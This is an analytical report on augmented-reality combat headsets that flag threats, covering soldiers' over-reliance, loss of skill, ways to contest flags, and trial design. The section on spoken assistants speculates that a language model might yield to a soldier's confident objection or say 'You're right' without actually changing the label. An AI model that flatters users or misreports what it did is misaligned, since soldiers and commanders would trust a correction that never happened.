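The evidence that people lose skill after using AI comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. The two main studies disagree. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors in Poland found at least one such growth in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of unaided examinations in the three months afterwards. Changes in the mix of patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

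*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before the period, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards, but the researchers found no improvement from before to after once they adjusted for differences between patients. Experienced doctors stayed between 27% and 28% throughout. The AI therefore helped inexperienced doctors while they were using it, but neither group clearly gained or lost skill.

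The Norwegian trial is better designed, because all three phases were planned in advance and the analysis adjusted for more differences. But some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and the results for experienced doctors are still compatible with a drop of about a quarter in their odds of finding a polyp.

Both findings could also be right. The Polish doctors were working with and without AI during the same months, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. People may search less carefully on days when an aid they are used to is missing, then recover once it is permanently removed. A soldier whose headset battery dies halfway through a patrol is in the same position as the Polish doctors. There appears to be no comparable study of soldiers and threat flags, so loss of skill is a plausible risk that armies should measure.

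### When a squad shares one picture

Armies often rely on a second soldier to catch the first one's mistake. Suppose each of two soldiers misses 20% of wrong flags. If they judge independently, they both miss a wrong flag 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20). If they look at the same misleading display, they can both miss it up to 20% of the time.

Two soldiers could both be fooled by 20% of wrong flags if one wrong flag in five marks a shape so convincing that it fools everyone, while the other four fool nobody. Each soldier is still fooled 20% of the time, but always by the same flags, so the second never catches the first one's mistakes. Adding more soldiers would not help. Four soldiers judging independently would all be fooled by only 0.16% of wrong flags, but here they would all be fooled by 20%.

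Real squads will usually fall somewhere in between. If p is each soldier's rate of failure and r is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p at 20% and r at 0.5, both fail 12% of the time, or three times as often as two independent soldiers.

Shared errors also make a confirmation over the radio weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 49% of flags are right, as with the better detector in the patrol example, and each soldier accepts 90% of right flags and 20% of wrong ones. A flag that one soldier has accepted has an 81% chance of being right. If a second soldier independently agrees, the chance rises to 95%. If he agrees only because he sees the same red outline, the chance stays at 81%, even though the squad leader has heard two people say "armed".

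The same problem can arise when only one soldier wears a display. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. A teammate who repeats the display's flag aloud may therefore pass on an error as effectively as a second headset would. The squad keeps more of its independent judgement if someone looks at the window before hearing whether the display has flagged it.

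### Measuring whether soldiers still judge for themselves

To find out whether soldiers rely too much on the display, units need to record what soldiers do as well as ask them. People's views of their own reasoning can be a poor guide to how well they use an aid, as Monfort and colleagues' results on trust suggest. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often wrote that they distrusted the machine's moral judgement, and none said they had followed it blindly, but these answers only record what they thought of their own reasoning.

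A simple measure is the share of right flags that a soldier follows minus the share of wrong flags that he follows. "Following" has to mean accepting the label, for instance by reporting an armed person, because looking towards a flag is what he is supposed to do. In this invented exercise, the display shows 100 flags, of which 80 are right:

| Soldier | Right flags followed | Wrong flags followed | All flags followed | Difference |
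|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks flags | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76% | 70 points |
| Follows almost everything | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 94% | 5 points |
| Ignores most flags | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20% | 0 points |

The soldier who follows almost every flag agrees with the machine most often but judges only 78 of the 100 correctly, compared with 88 for the soldier who checks.

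High agreement can also be a good sign. Suppose a better machine shows 1,000 flags, of which 980 are right. A soldier who checks them might follow 970 of the right flags and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so he agrees with the machine 97% of the time and scores 79 points. Another soldier who accepts every flag without checking agrees 100% of the time and scores zero. An official who saw only the agreement rates could not tell that the second soldier had stopped making judgements.

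The difference between the shares of right and wrong flags that a soldier accepts depends on how well he can see as well as how hard he tries, so a soldier with a poor view may check every flag and still score badly. It also treats rejecting a right flag and accepting a wrong one as equally serious, so a unit should report both shares alongside it. It does not measure whether soldiers find threats that the display did not flag. To measure that, an exercise needs to include some armed people whom the display leaves unmarked and compare how many of them soldiers find with the display on and off.

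A good machine also makes too few errors for a unit to measure how often soldiers accept them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Twelve readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, which is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. If a display were wrong as often as that AI, a unit would need nearly 900 flags to see 20 wrong ones. If a soldier followed 4 of those 20, his true rate of following wrong flags could still plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Units will have to plant wrong flags in exercises and pool the results of many soldiers. They should not plant too many, because soldiers who expect errors check more than they would on patrol.

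Recording a soldier's judgement before and after the flag appears shows whether he changed his mind. The unit can then calculate the two rates that Chanda and colleagues used, which are how often he accepts a correction when he is wrong and how often he keeps a correct answer when the flag is wrong. Estimating these rates takes many trials, since the doctor was right and the model was wrong in only 48 of the study's 736 decisions. Answering first may itself make soldiers think harder, so the results could understate how much they rely on flags when they have no time to answer first.

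Eye tracking can show whether a soldier looked at the man's hands between seeing the flag and reporting it, and how long he looked at unmarked doorways. If he never looked at the hands, he cannot have checked them. But looking does not prove that he checked, because he may not have taken in what he saw, as the study of drivers with windscreen displays suggests.

Skill has to be measured over months. A unit could follow the Norwegian design and test the same soldiers without the display before they receive it, at intervals while they use it, and again after a period without it. A comparison squad that never receives it would show how much of any change comes from the season or other training. Small losses would still be hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall from 80% to 75% in the share of armed people that soldiers find would take about 1,100 sightings in each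 phase, whereas detecting a fall to 65% would take about 140. In some tests, the unit should also switch the display off without warning mid-exercise, because a soldier who does well on a planned day without it may still search badly in the first minutes after it fails.

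## Giving soldiers ways to contest a flag

A soldier who sees that the man at the window is holding a curtain rail needs to be able to do more than ignore the red outline. Otherwise, the label "armed person" stays on the network, where another squad may plan around it. Contesting a flag means questioning, rejecting, correcting, suspending or escalating the machine's judgement in a way that the system must respond to. When this stops or reverses an action, it is called an override.

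### What makes a contest possible

To contest a flag, a soldier must notice it, see evidence that could count against it, and have time to act, and the system must change as a result. If the software sends a flag only to a commander's map, the soldier with the best view of what was flagged never learns that there is something to dispute. If his lens shows just an outline and a label, he knows how the software classified the object but not why. He may recognise a mistake only after the squad has opened fire. If he rejects a flag and it returns a second later, he will probably stop contesting flags.

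Research on civilian decisions has identified similar conditions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics. The submissions called for an accessible process that notifies people of a decision and explains it well enough for them to find grounds for a challenge. Most described an appeal after the decision, which suits a refused loan. A shot cannot be reversed on appeal, so a combat display has to let soldiers contest a flag before anyone acts on it.

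*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a machine must revise how it makes decisions when a challenge succeeds. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats contestability as a way to reverse a decision. It notes that an earlier formal scheme, in which people challenge a decision by citing norms, is hard to put into practice because someone must first write every norm in logic and rank the strength of the arguments. Few armies could do that for a village street, so simple controls are a more realistic starting point.

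*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, is a rare military example. Its design includes the chain of evidence behind each threat estimate so that a person can reject the estimate. A person must also approve any recommendation that could affect a weapon before it takes effect, which gives them time to contest it.

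### Six ways to contest, from a press to a phone call

The table lists the acts in one possible design, roughly in order of how much effort they take and how many people they involve. All the times are invented.

| Act | Control | Time | If the soldier does nothing | What the system records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | One press removes every overlay | 0.5 seconds | Overlays stay on | When, for how long, and which flags were showing |
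| Raw feed | Holding a button shows the sensor image without labels | 3 seconds | The labelled view stays | Which image he viewed and for how long |
| Reject or relabel | One press rejects the selected flag; turning a dial picks another label | 1 to 4 seconds | The flag stays "unconfirmed" | Old and new labels, who changed them, and from where |
| Hold an action | One press stops any strike or drone task linked to the flag | 1 second | Nothing irreversible starts without approval | What stopped, who stopped it and who later released it |
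| Ask a second person | Send the location, without the label, and ask what they see | 15 seconds | The flag stays "unconfirmed" | Both answers, and whether the second person had already seen the flag |
| Escalate | Send the flag, the evidence and the objection to a commander | 1 to 5 minutes | Any hold stays in place | The objection, the decision and the reason |

The defaults matter because a soldier under fire will often not respond to a flag. His silence should never count as agreement, so the system should send a flag as his report only if he confirms it.

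Anduril's reworked controls let soldiers call up and dismiss information. Quay Barnett told DefenseScoop that the company had replaced poor buttons with a dial that the soldier can also press. A short hold brings up quick information, a long hold opens a more detailed view, and letting go dismisses it. A "kill mode" clears the display, leaving what Barnett called an "organic field of view". Some functions that used to take about 21 clicks now take two. At half a second per click, that would cut the time from more than ten seconds to one, which could determine whether a soldier uses a function at all.

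These controls make it easy to hide information, but Barnett did not describe a control for disputing it. Clearing the lens removes the red outline from one soldier's view but may leave it on everyone else's, so clearing alone does not contest the flag. Barnett also did not say whether the command silences urgent alerts or leaves a record. A sensible design would keep the sound or vibration for incoming drones and show a small dot to remind the soldier that the overlays are off. At night, clearing the overlays on Anduril's planned digital version would still leave the soldier with only a camera picture.

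The raw feed takes longer because the soldier has to interpret it. It should stay centred on the flagged spot, or he will spend the three seconds finding the window again. For relabelling, a short list such as "no weapon", "friendly" and "can't tell" is probably enough. Without "can't tell", a soldier who is unsure has to either endorse or reject the flag.

A hold takes only one press, but it can delay other people, so it sits below rejection in the table. It should apply to drones, artillery and other weapons that act through the network, but it should never lock the soldier's own rifle, since he may need it to defend himself. The question to a second person should be open, such as "What do you see at the upstairs window?", to get an independent judgement, because asking "Is he armed?" passes on the machine's answer.

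### Arguing with a spoken assistant

Voice control would add another way to contest a flag. A soldier could say "That's a curtain rail", and a language model could look for evidence and reply. There appears to be little direct research on how such assistants respond to soldiers' objections, but the model might accept an objection simply because the soldier sounded sure, or support a wrong label with a fluent explanation that the soldier has no time to check.

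People who work with AI models on quiz-style questions seldom overrule them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that only 7.7% of final answers differed from both of the AI responses people had seen. Even highly confident people kept their own answer only 38.1% of the time. Deferring was mostly sensible, because people alone answered little more than a third of the questions correctly, while human-AI teams reached 81.7%. A soldier with a direct view of a window may know more than the assistant, so he would need to overrule it more often than these participants did.

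When soldiers need to contest a flag urgently, a few fixed phrases such as "reject", "show me" and "hold" would be safer than conversation. Each phrase should do the same thing as its matching button and leave the same record. The assistant should then state what changed, such as "Flag rejected, drone still watching", because it could reply "You're right" without changing the label. Gunfire and shouting will sometimes cause speech recognition errors, so a physical control has to remain.

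The stakes are higher if the soldier commands an AI agent that commands drones and robots, as Rivet's chief executive described to Terrill. A hold then has to reach every machine the agent has already sent out. The display should show which machines have acknowledged the hold, since a drone that has lost its connection may continue with the old task.

### What happens to a rejected flag

Neither the Army nor its contractors appear to have published how a rejected label travels through their networks, so the rules here come from working through the example. First, a rejection should reach at least everyone who received the flag. If the squad, a drone operator and a headquarters all received "armed person", they all need the correction, and anyone who has acted on the flag also needs an alert.

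Deleting a rejected flag from every soldier's display would go too far, because soldiers also reject correct flags. Suppose 49% of flags are right, as with the better detector in the patrol example, and a soldier rejects 10% of right flags and 80% of wrong ones. Of 100 flags, he would reject about 5 that are right and 41 that are wrong, so a person whose flag he rejects still has an 11% chance of being armed. A grey outline marked "disputed" would give the rest of the squad more information than no marking at all.

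The weights from the threshold rule can determine when to remove even the grey outline. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the outline should stay as long as the odds against the person being armed are below 25 to 1. After one soldier rejects the flag, the odds are about 8 to 1, so the outline stays. If a second soldier independently rejects it, the odds rise to about 67 to 1 and the outline can be removed. With the poorer detector, only 16% of flags are right, so a single rejection brings the odds to 42 to 1, which is enough to remove the outline.

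If one soldier accepts the flag and another rejects it, and they judged independently, the chance that the man is armed is about 35%. The vote is tied, but knowing how each soldier saw the man might resolve the disagreement, as one may have looked through binoculars and the other through smoke. The display should therefore show both judgements with the viewpoint and time of each.

Disagreements between the soldier and a commander are harder to resolve. The soldier may have the better view, while the commander may have a drone picture or an intelligence report that the soldier lacks. The commander has to be able to decide what the unit does, but can do so without erasing the soldier's judgement. If the commander keeps the flag, other units should see "commander: armed; soldier on scene: no weapon seen" rather than a plain red outline.

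Software could also restore the flag without anyone deciding it should. Detection runs on every video frame, so a rejection that applies to only one frame lasts a thirtieth of a second. Treating the rejection as evidence isn't enough either. With the figures above, a rejection cuts the odds that the man is armed to an eighth. If the software treats every frame as independent evidence, and each new frame multiplies the odds by 1.5, as the man's score of 0.60 implied, six frames outweigh the rejection. That takes a fifth of a second, although the camera has recorded nothing new.

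The software should count repeated frames of the same view as one piece of evidence and restore the flag only when something changes, such as a second sensor detecting a rifle or the man putting down the rail and picking up another object. The display should then show the reason for the new flag. If a drone filmed the man twenty seconds before the soldier rejected the flag, its report shouldn't cancel the rejection just because it arrived afterwards. A rejection made while the headset is offline must also stay in effect when the network reconnects.

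It is less clear whether the rejection should apply to the man or to the window. If it applies to the man, the software may mistake him for somebody else and flag him again each time he steps away from the window and returns. If it applies to the window, the judgement about the first man would also cover a gunman who appears there later. A reasonable compromise is to apply it to the man and, for a minute or two, add a note to any new flag at that window saying that a soldier rejected the last one.

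### Lowering a label and raising one

The display could make it easier for soldiers to lower a label, say from "armed person" to "no weapon", than to raise one. The argument for this is strongest where most flags are wrong, because soldiers will have the most to correct there. Wrongly raising a label also causes a different harm from wrongly lowering one. A wrongly raised label can lead several people to shoot someone, and they may all believe that a colleague has confirmed the label.

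The crew of USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct "civilian" identification, which shows the risk of changing a label to a more threatening one. A rule requiring a stated reason or a second person's confirmation before anyone changed "civilian" to "hostile" might have slowed them down. It is impossible to know whether the rule would have changed the outcome, because crew members who share a mistaken belief can confirm it for each other.

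The argument against making soldiers pick a reason from a menu is that the delay could get someone killed when a soldier spots an unmarked gunman and has to warn the squad at once. Lowering a label can also be deadly, since 11% of the people whose flags soldiers reject would be armed.

Separating warnings from labels removes much of the conflict. Any soldier should be able to mark a place with one press, showing the others where to look and who marked it. Changing a protective label, such as "hands raised" or "friendly", to a threat label should require a second person's agreement, but nobody should have to update a label before defending himself. A soldier should be able to lower a label on his own display with one press. On everyone else's display, the flag should then change to "disputed" until another person agrees or the odds justify removing it.

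### A budget in seconds

Soldiers can use these ways to contest a flag only if they have enough time left after their other tasks. In the hypothetical time budget below, a gunman could fire five seconds after the flag appears, while a headquarters has 20 minutes to decide on a planned strike.

| Sudden contact | Seconds | Planned strike | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the flag and turn | 1.0 | Read the recommendation and its evidence | 2 |
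| Look at the man's hands | 1.5 | View the raw feed from two sensors | 3 |
| Decide | 0.5 | Have an analyst judge the images without the label | 4 |
| Move towards cover or aim | 1.0 | Ask a unit that can see the place | 5 |
| | | Commander hears objections and decides | 4 |
| **Total** | **4.0 of 5** | **Total** | **18 of 20** |

In the sudden contact, the soldier has one second left. He has time to press for clear view or, just barely, to reject the flag with one press, but not to view the raw feed or ask a teammate. He doesn't need to contest the flag before taking cover, though, because taking cover does little harm if the flag is wrong. Getting behind a wall first may gain him another twenty seconds, enough to view the raw feed and ask someone at a different angle.

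Experiments suggest that these invented times are not too generous. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), people sorted objects into hostile and non-hostile during two-minute rounds. Their results were fairly close to a simple model in which each object takes 12 seconds and any object after the tenth gets a random label. If 15 flags appeared in a market within two minutes, a soldier working at that pace could check ten and would have no time to judge the other five.

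The planned strike allows time for every act in the table of controls, including escalation. Armies may also have a legal duty to verify the target. Time runs short when recommendations pile up. If the software proposes ten strikes an hour and each takes a team 18 minutes to check, the headquarters needs three teams working without a break. With one team, each strike gets six minutes, and the team will probably drop the question to the unit on the ground first.

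Decisions that take longer than five seconds have to be made before the patrol. These include the detection threshold, whether the display labels people at all in a given district, which alerts stay on in clear view, and who may lift a hold. A standing order can also state that a flag alone never justifies firing, so the soldier doesn't have to work out in the moment how far to trust it.

A dispute about the Israeli military's use of Lavender, a targeting system, in Gaza illustrates why these earlier choices matter. According to early reports, people had only seconds to check each target the system generated. Kahn and colleagues write that this was probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, giving people more time to check each target would not have changed the main decision, which was what confidence levels to accept.

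### Do the remedies work?

One remedy is to have people make a judgement before they see the machine's answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) tested this in an invented medical task, in which 159 people chose medicines for sick aliens. Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice took 56 seconds per case, while those who saw the advice from the start took 39 seconds. The first group agreed with wrong or second-best advice 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the second. Accuracy was about the same, at 75% and 72% respectively.

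The gap in agreement is less certain than it looks, because the paper's tests found a clear difference only between answering first and a third format, which randomly gave advice before the person answered, afterwards or not at all. That third format did worst under time pressure, with 65% accuracy and 65% agreement with faulty advice. A headset that sometimes shows a flag at once and sometimes waits might therefore be worse than one that consistently does either.

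A much shorter delay may also help. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people wore a virtual-reality headset and watched a dim landscape from a simulated drone. They had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target, and a marker's colour, red or blue, showed the AI's opinion. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time if the colour appeared at once and 61.1% if it appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later.

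Baker and colleagues also combined the separate answers into simulated teams of eight. When the AI's label was wrong, the teams were right 74% of the time if it appeared instantly and every time if it was delayed. This supports asking a second soldier, provided that both have looked before the label appears. But the team members never spoke to each other, and the delayed AI was also more reliable overall (90% against 78%), which may have changed how people treated it. Some people may also have answered before the delayed label arrived.

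The order in which people see AI output matters outside military tasks too. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of products swayed people more when they came before other customers' reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists saw AI findings either immediately or after making a provisional decision. That paper suggests, however, that AI may help most when it disrupts a person's thinking least.

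Judging first can also lead to worse decisions when time is short. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write a reasoned decision. With 10 minutes, people who had a language model only for the first third of the time scored 3.8 on average, and those who had it only for the last third scored 1.9. With 30 minutes, the early group scored 4.5 and the late group 5.8, though this difference was not statistically clear. Writing essays is very different from combat, but the results fit the view that judging first suits a headquarters, which has time for it, better than a squad in contact, which usually does not.

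The evidence is stronger for prompts that force a check. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time offered suggestions. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

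| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forced checks recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions and brought no overall gain. People found the system more complex with the checks, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cautions that too much disruption can add to mental load and reduce performance. On this evidence, the display should force a check before a strike or before someone passes a flag to another unit, but not when a soldier has to move.

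Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes giving people evidence for and against each possibility instead of an answer to accept or reject. For the man at the window, the display might list "long, straight object" as evidence for a rifle and "object extends past both sides of the window" as evidence against one. Miller recommends the method for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, when the person has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that the method takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

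Tests have given mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that showing people evidence for and against made their decisions more accurate than giving them recommendations did and reduced their reliance on the machine, although they ignored good advice slightly more often. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who explored evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who received one, and took 48.5 seconds rather than 28.9.

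People did require less evidence before saying yes when the AI gave a recommendation. Their threshold fell by 0.19 standard deviations with a recommendation and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, but didn't clearly change when the AI gave only evidence. Knowing more about the task didn't prevent the drop. Benk and Miller call it a hidden bias, but people without AI were very reluctant to say yes, so the lower threshold was closer to neutral. That may do no harm in a word puzzle, but when "yes" means "armed", soldiers could treat more unarmed people as threats, and the overall accuracy figure wouldn't reveal it.

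### The cost of a delay

The most serious objection to letting soldiers contest a flag is that contesting takes time, and delays in combat get people killed. The evidence partly supports this objection. Forced checks and evidence-based advice often added many seconds, and several of the experiments found no gain in overall accuracy.

A rough calculation indicates when a check is still worthwhile. Suppose soldiers would otherwise fire on a flag, and that a check prevents a quarter of the wrong shootings, in line with the fall from 64% to 48% in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Let q be the share of flags that are right and d the added chance that the delay costs a soldier's life when the flag is right. Counting every life equally, and assuming that each wrong shooting kills someone, the check saves lives when:

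0.25(1 − q) > qd

If 49% of flags are right, the check is worthwhile unless the delay adds more than 26 percentage points to the soldier's risk. That limit falls to 1.3 points if 95% are right, and to 0.25 points if 99% are. The objection to the check therefore gets stronger as the detector improves and as the enemy gets closer to firing, so a soldier facing a raised rifle at 20 metres should not have to answer a prompt.

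Most of the controls don't impose that delay, because soldiers use them only when they doubt a flag, and they can usually take cover first. Wrong flags also waste time. A squad that takes cover because the display flagged a curtain rail stops watching the rest of the street.

The objection is even weaker for planned strikes. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that the US military's Maven Smart System gave senior commanders in the war with Iran information within minutes that used to take hours or days to prepare. A headquarters that saves hours this way has time to spend 18 minutes disputing a target, though its commanders may prefer to use that time to strike more targets.

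## Testing the soldier and the display together

Suppose a patrol passes 100 armed people. The detector flags 80 of them, and soldiers confirm 95% of those flags. They also find 60% of the 20 people the detector missed, for a total of 88. The manufacturer then improves the detector so that it flags 85. If soldiers still confirm 95% of the flags but come to rely on the detector and find only 20% of the other 15 people, the total falls to about 84. A test of the software on stored images would show that the detector had improved, but not that the squad now finds fewer armed people.

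The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, requires testers to evaluate the software together with its users. Testers must also assess the consequences of the system's errors and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual leaves the design of the trial and the pass mark to each programme.

### A trial with four conditions

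To separate the display's benefits from its harms, testers could have squads search similar streets under four conditions. Role-players act as the population, some carrying rifles and others carrying rakes or curtain rails. The soldiers' weapons fire laser pulses instead of bullets.

| Condition | What soldiers use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Their current goggles, rifle sights and tablets | How well they do today |
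| Correct aid | The display, with every flag right and every armed person flagged | The most the display could help |
| Planted errors | The display, with a known number of wrong, missing and misplaced flags | What its mistakes cost |
| Aid removed | Current equipment again, after months with the display | Whether they have lost skill |

Testers know where every role-player is, so they can script the flags for the second and third conditions. Scripted flags can show how soldiers respond to errors, but not how often the real detector makes them. The trial therefore needs some runs with the real detector, and the scripted flags in the main comparison should be wrong about as often as the detector is.

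Squads should go through the first three conditions in different orders and never see the same scene twice, or the effect of practice could be mistaken for a benefit of the display. The fourth condition has to come last, so a comparison squad should train for the same months without the display. The same man with the same curtain rail should appear in several conditions, in front of different squads. If soldiers aim at him 3% of the time without a flag and 15% with one, the flag probably caused the difference.

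For each squad, testers need at least four counts:

- **Unmarked threats missed:** armed role-players whom the display did not flag and nobody reported.
- **Wrong flags followed:** separate totals for reporting, aiming at and firing on the person flagged.
- **Contests attempted:** every objection, including button presses and spoken commands that the system failed to register.
- **Contests that took effect:** corrections that reached everyone who had received the flag before any of them acted on it.

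Suppose the display shows 100 wrong flags. Watching a replay, soldiers say they had recognised 70 as wrong. They tried to contest 40 of those, and 18 of the corrections reached everyone in time. Simpler controls or more training might help with the 30 flags that soldiers recognised as wrong but did not contest. The other 22 corrections probably failed because of a fault in the software or the network. Testers should also count the correct flags that soldiers reject, because a fast correction is dangerous when the soldier is mistaken.

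The display's log can't supply all of this, because it has no entry for an armed man the cameras missed. Testers also need trackers on the role-players and separate video of the street.

### How many trials are enough

The worst outcome is that soldiers shoot an unarmed person because of a wrong flag. This should be rare, which makes it hard to measure. If it happens at a rate of p per wrong flag, the chance of seeing no such shooting in n independent trials is:

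(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 wrong flags and no shootings, testers can rule out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. One shooting in 300 would raise that limit to 1.6%.

In the earlier patrol example, the better detector produced about ten wrong flags per patrol. If soldiers shot in response to 1% of them, there would still be a wrong shooting about every ten patrols. To rule out a rate higher than one wrong shooting per 1,000 patrols, testers would need to show soldiers 30,000 wrong flags without any of them leading to a shooting.

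Trials also count for less when the same soldiers repeat them, because a cautious soldier tends to be cautious every time. A rough estimate of the equivalent number of independent trials is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per soldier, and ρ is how strongly one soldier's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If 30 soldiers each face ten wrong flags and ρ is 0.2, the 300 trials provide as much evidence as about 107 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to 2.8%. If ρ is 1, they provide only as much as 30, and one soldier in ten could be prone to shooting without the test revealing it. Reusing a few scenes, or showing a whole squad the same flag, weakens the evidence further. If nobody shoots during the test, testers can't calculate ρ from the shootings, so they would have to estimate it from something more common, such as how often each soldier reports a wrongly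 flagged person as armed.

Anduril plans to supply 170 prototypes for the next phase of SBMC testing. If 170 soldiers were each shown one wrong flag and none fired, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of firing in response to a wrong flag would be about 1.8%.

Simulators can provide far more trials than field tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, supports simulation in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) because live tests cannot cover every combat scenario, but it wants testers to keep checking the simulations against physical tests. For a headset, testers could compare how often soldiers report wrongly flagged people, and how often they aim at them, in the simulator and in field tests. Field tests would probably produce too few shootings to compare.

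### Setting the pass mark

A trial's average accuracy can hide how badly a display harms soldiers' judgement when its flags are wrong. Suppose soldiers judge 80% of people correctly without the display. With it, they judge 92% correctly when a flag is right and 50% when it is wrong. In a trial where 90% of flags are right, the display raises their accuracy to 88%, and a buyer might approve it. In a village where 49% of flags are right, the same display would lower their accuracy to 71%.

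A safer pass mark requires the display to meet each of several criteria. The values below are invented, and an official would have to set the real ones before seeing any results.

| Question | The display passes only if |
|---|---|
| Does it help overall? | Squads find at least 5 percentage points more armed people than with current equipment, even with planted errors |
| How dangerous is a wrong flag? | Soldiers fire on wrongly flagged people at most 1 point more often than on the same role-players without the display |
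| Do soldiers still search for themselves? | They find at most 5 points fewer of the unmarked threats than they do without the display |
| Can they correct it? | At least 90% of contests against wrong flags take effect before anyone acts on the flag |
| Can they manage without it? | After months of use, they do at most 5 points worse unaided than the comparison squad |

Testers should have 95% confidence that the display meets each requirement. A finding of "no significant difference" in shootings in a small trial does not show that the display is safe. If soldiers fire on 1% of these unarmed role-players with or without the display, testers would need about 1,200 independent wrong flags, and as many encounters without the display, for an 80% chance of showing that any increase is below 1 percentage point.

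Strict limits could keep a display from soldiers whose lives it would save. Approving each function separately partly addresses this concern, because a headset that fails on "armed person" labels could still go into service with drone alerts and friendly positions. The concern remains strong for functions such as "possible weapon" marks, which both save soldiers and endanger bystanders. Someone with the authority to approve such a function would have to state how much added risk to bystanders is acceptable.

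### What the Army's IVAS tests found

The Army tested IVAS, SBMC's predecessor, for more than five years. DOT&E's public accounts of those tests contain useful comparisons with existing equipment but very little about machine flags.

| Date | Test | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Small teams with an adapted HoloLens 2 | Soldiers and marines responded favourably in surveys |
| October to November 2019 | Squads and platoons with a second prototype | Useful for moving in formation by day; least useful indoors, at night and close to the enemy |
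| October to November 2020 | A company-sized unit with the first military design | DOT&E put the details in a restricted version of its report |
| April 2021 | A 48-hour company mission and comparisons with current equipment | Again restricted |
| March 2022 | An improved version of the fourth prototype | It met its main reliability requirement, but earlier deficiencies remained |
| May to June 2022 | Operational demonstration of IVAS 1.0 | The company did better with its current equipment |
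| August 2024 | Two infantry squads with IVAS 1.2 | The programme office used the data internally |
| April 2025 | Planned operational assessment of IVAS 1.2 | The Army cancelled it |

The 2022 demonstration at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, came closest to the trial described above. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also used both sets of equipment on three live-fire ranges, by day and by night. DOT&E reported that the company was more successful in its missions with its current equipment. On the range where soldiers manoeuvred in pairs, those using IVAS hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly.

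Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, headache, eyestrain, nausea or neck strain. According to Task & Purpose, DOT&E's fuller report called these "mission-affecting physical impairments". Soldiers also complained that they could not tell friend from foe, had difficulty shooting and had limited peripheral vision.

The live-fire comparison is the stronger evidence, because soldiers repeated the same tasks with both sets of equipment, whereas the mission comparison included only one mission without IVAS. The public account omits the size of the differences. A year later, DOT&E said it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective, because it did not represent the version the Army meant to produce. The redesigned IVAS 1.2 never had an operational test. None of the three versions was ready for fielding after nearly $2 billion of investment, according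 to Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026).

Shortly before the 2022 demonstration, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that the Army had surveyed soldiers throughout the programme without defining how much acceptance would be enough. The auditors reviewed 56 questions from a survey of soldiers after the April 2021 test. The answers were both positive and negative, but the public version of the audit leaves out the figures. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use, or might not use as intended.

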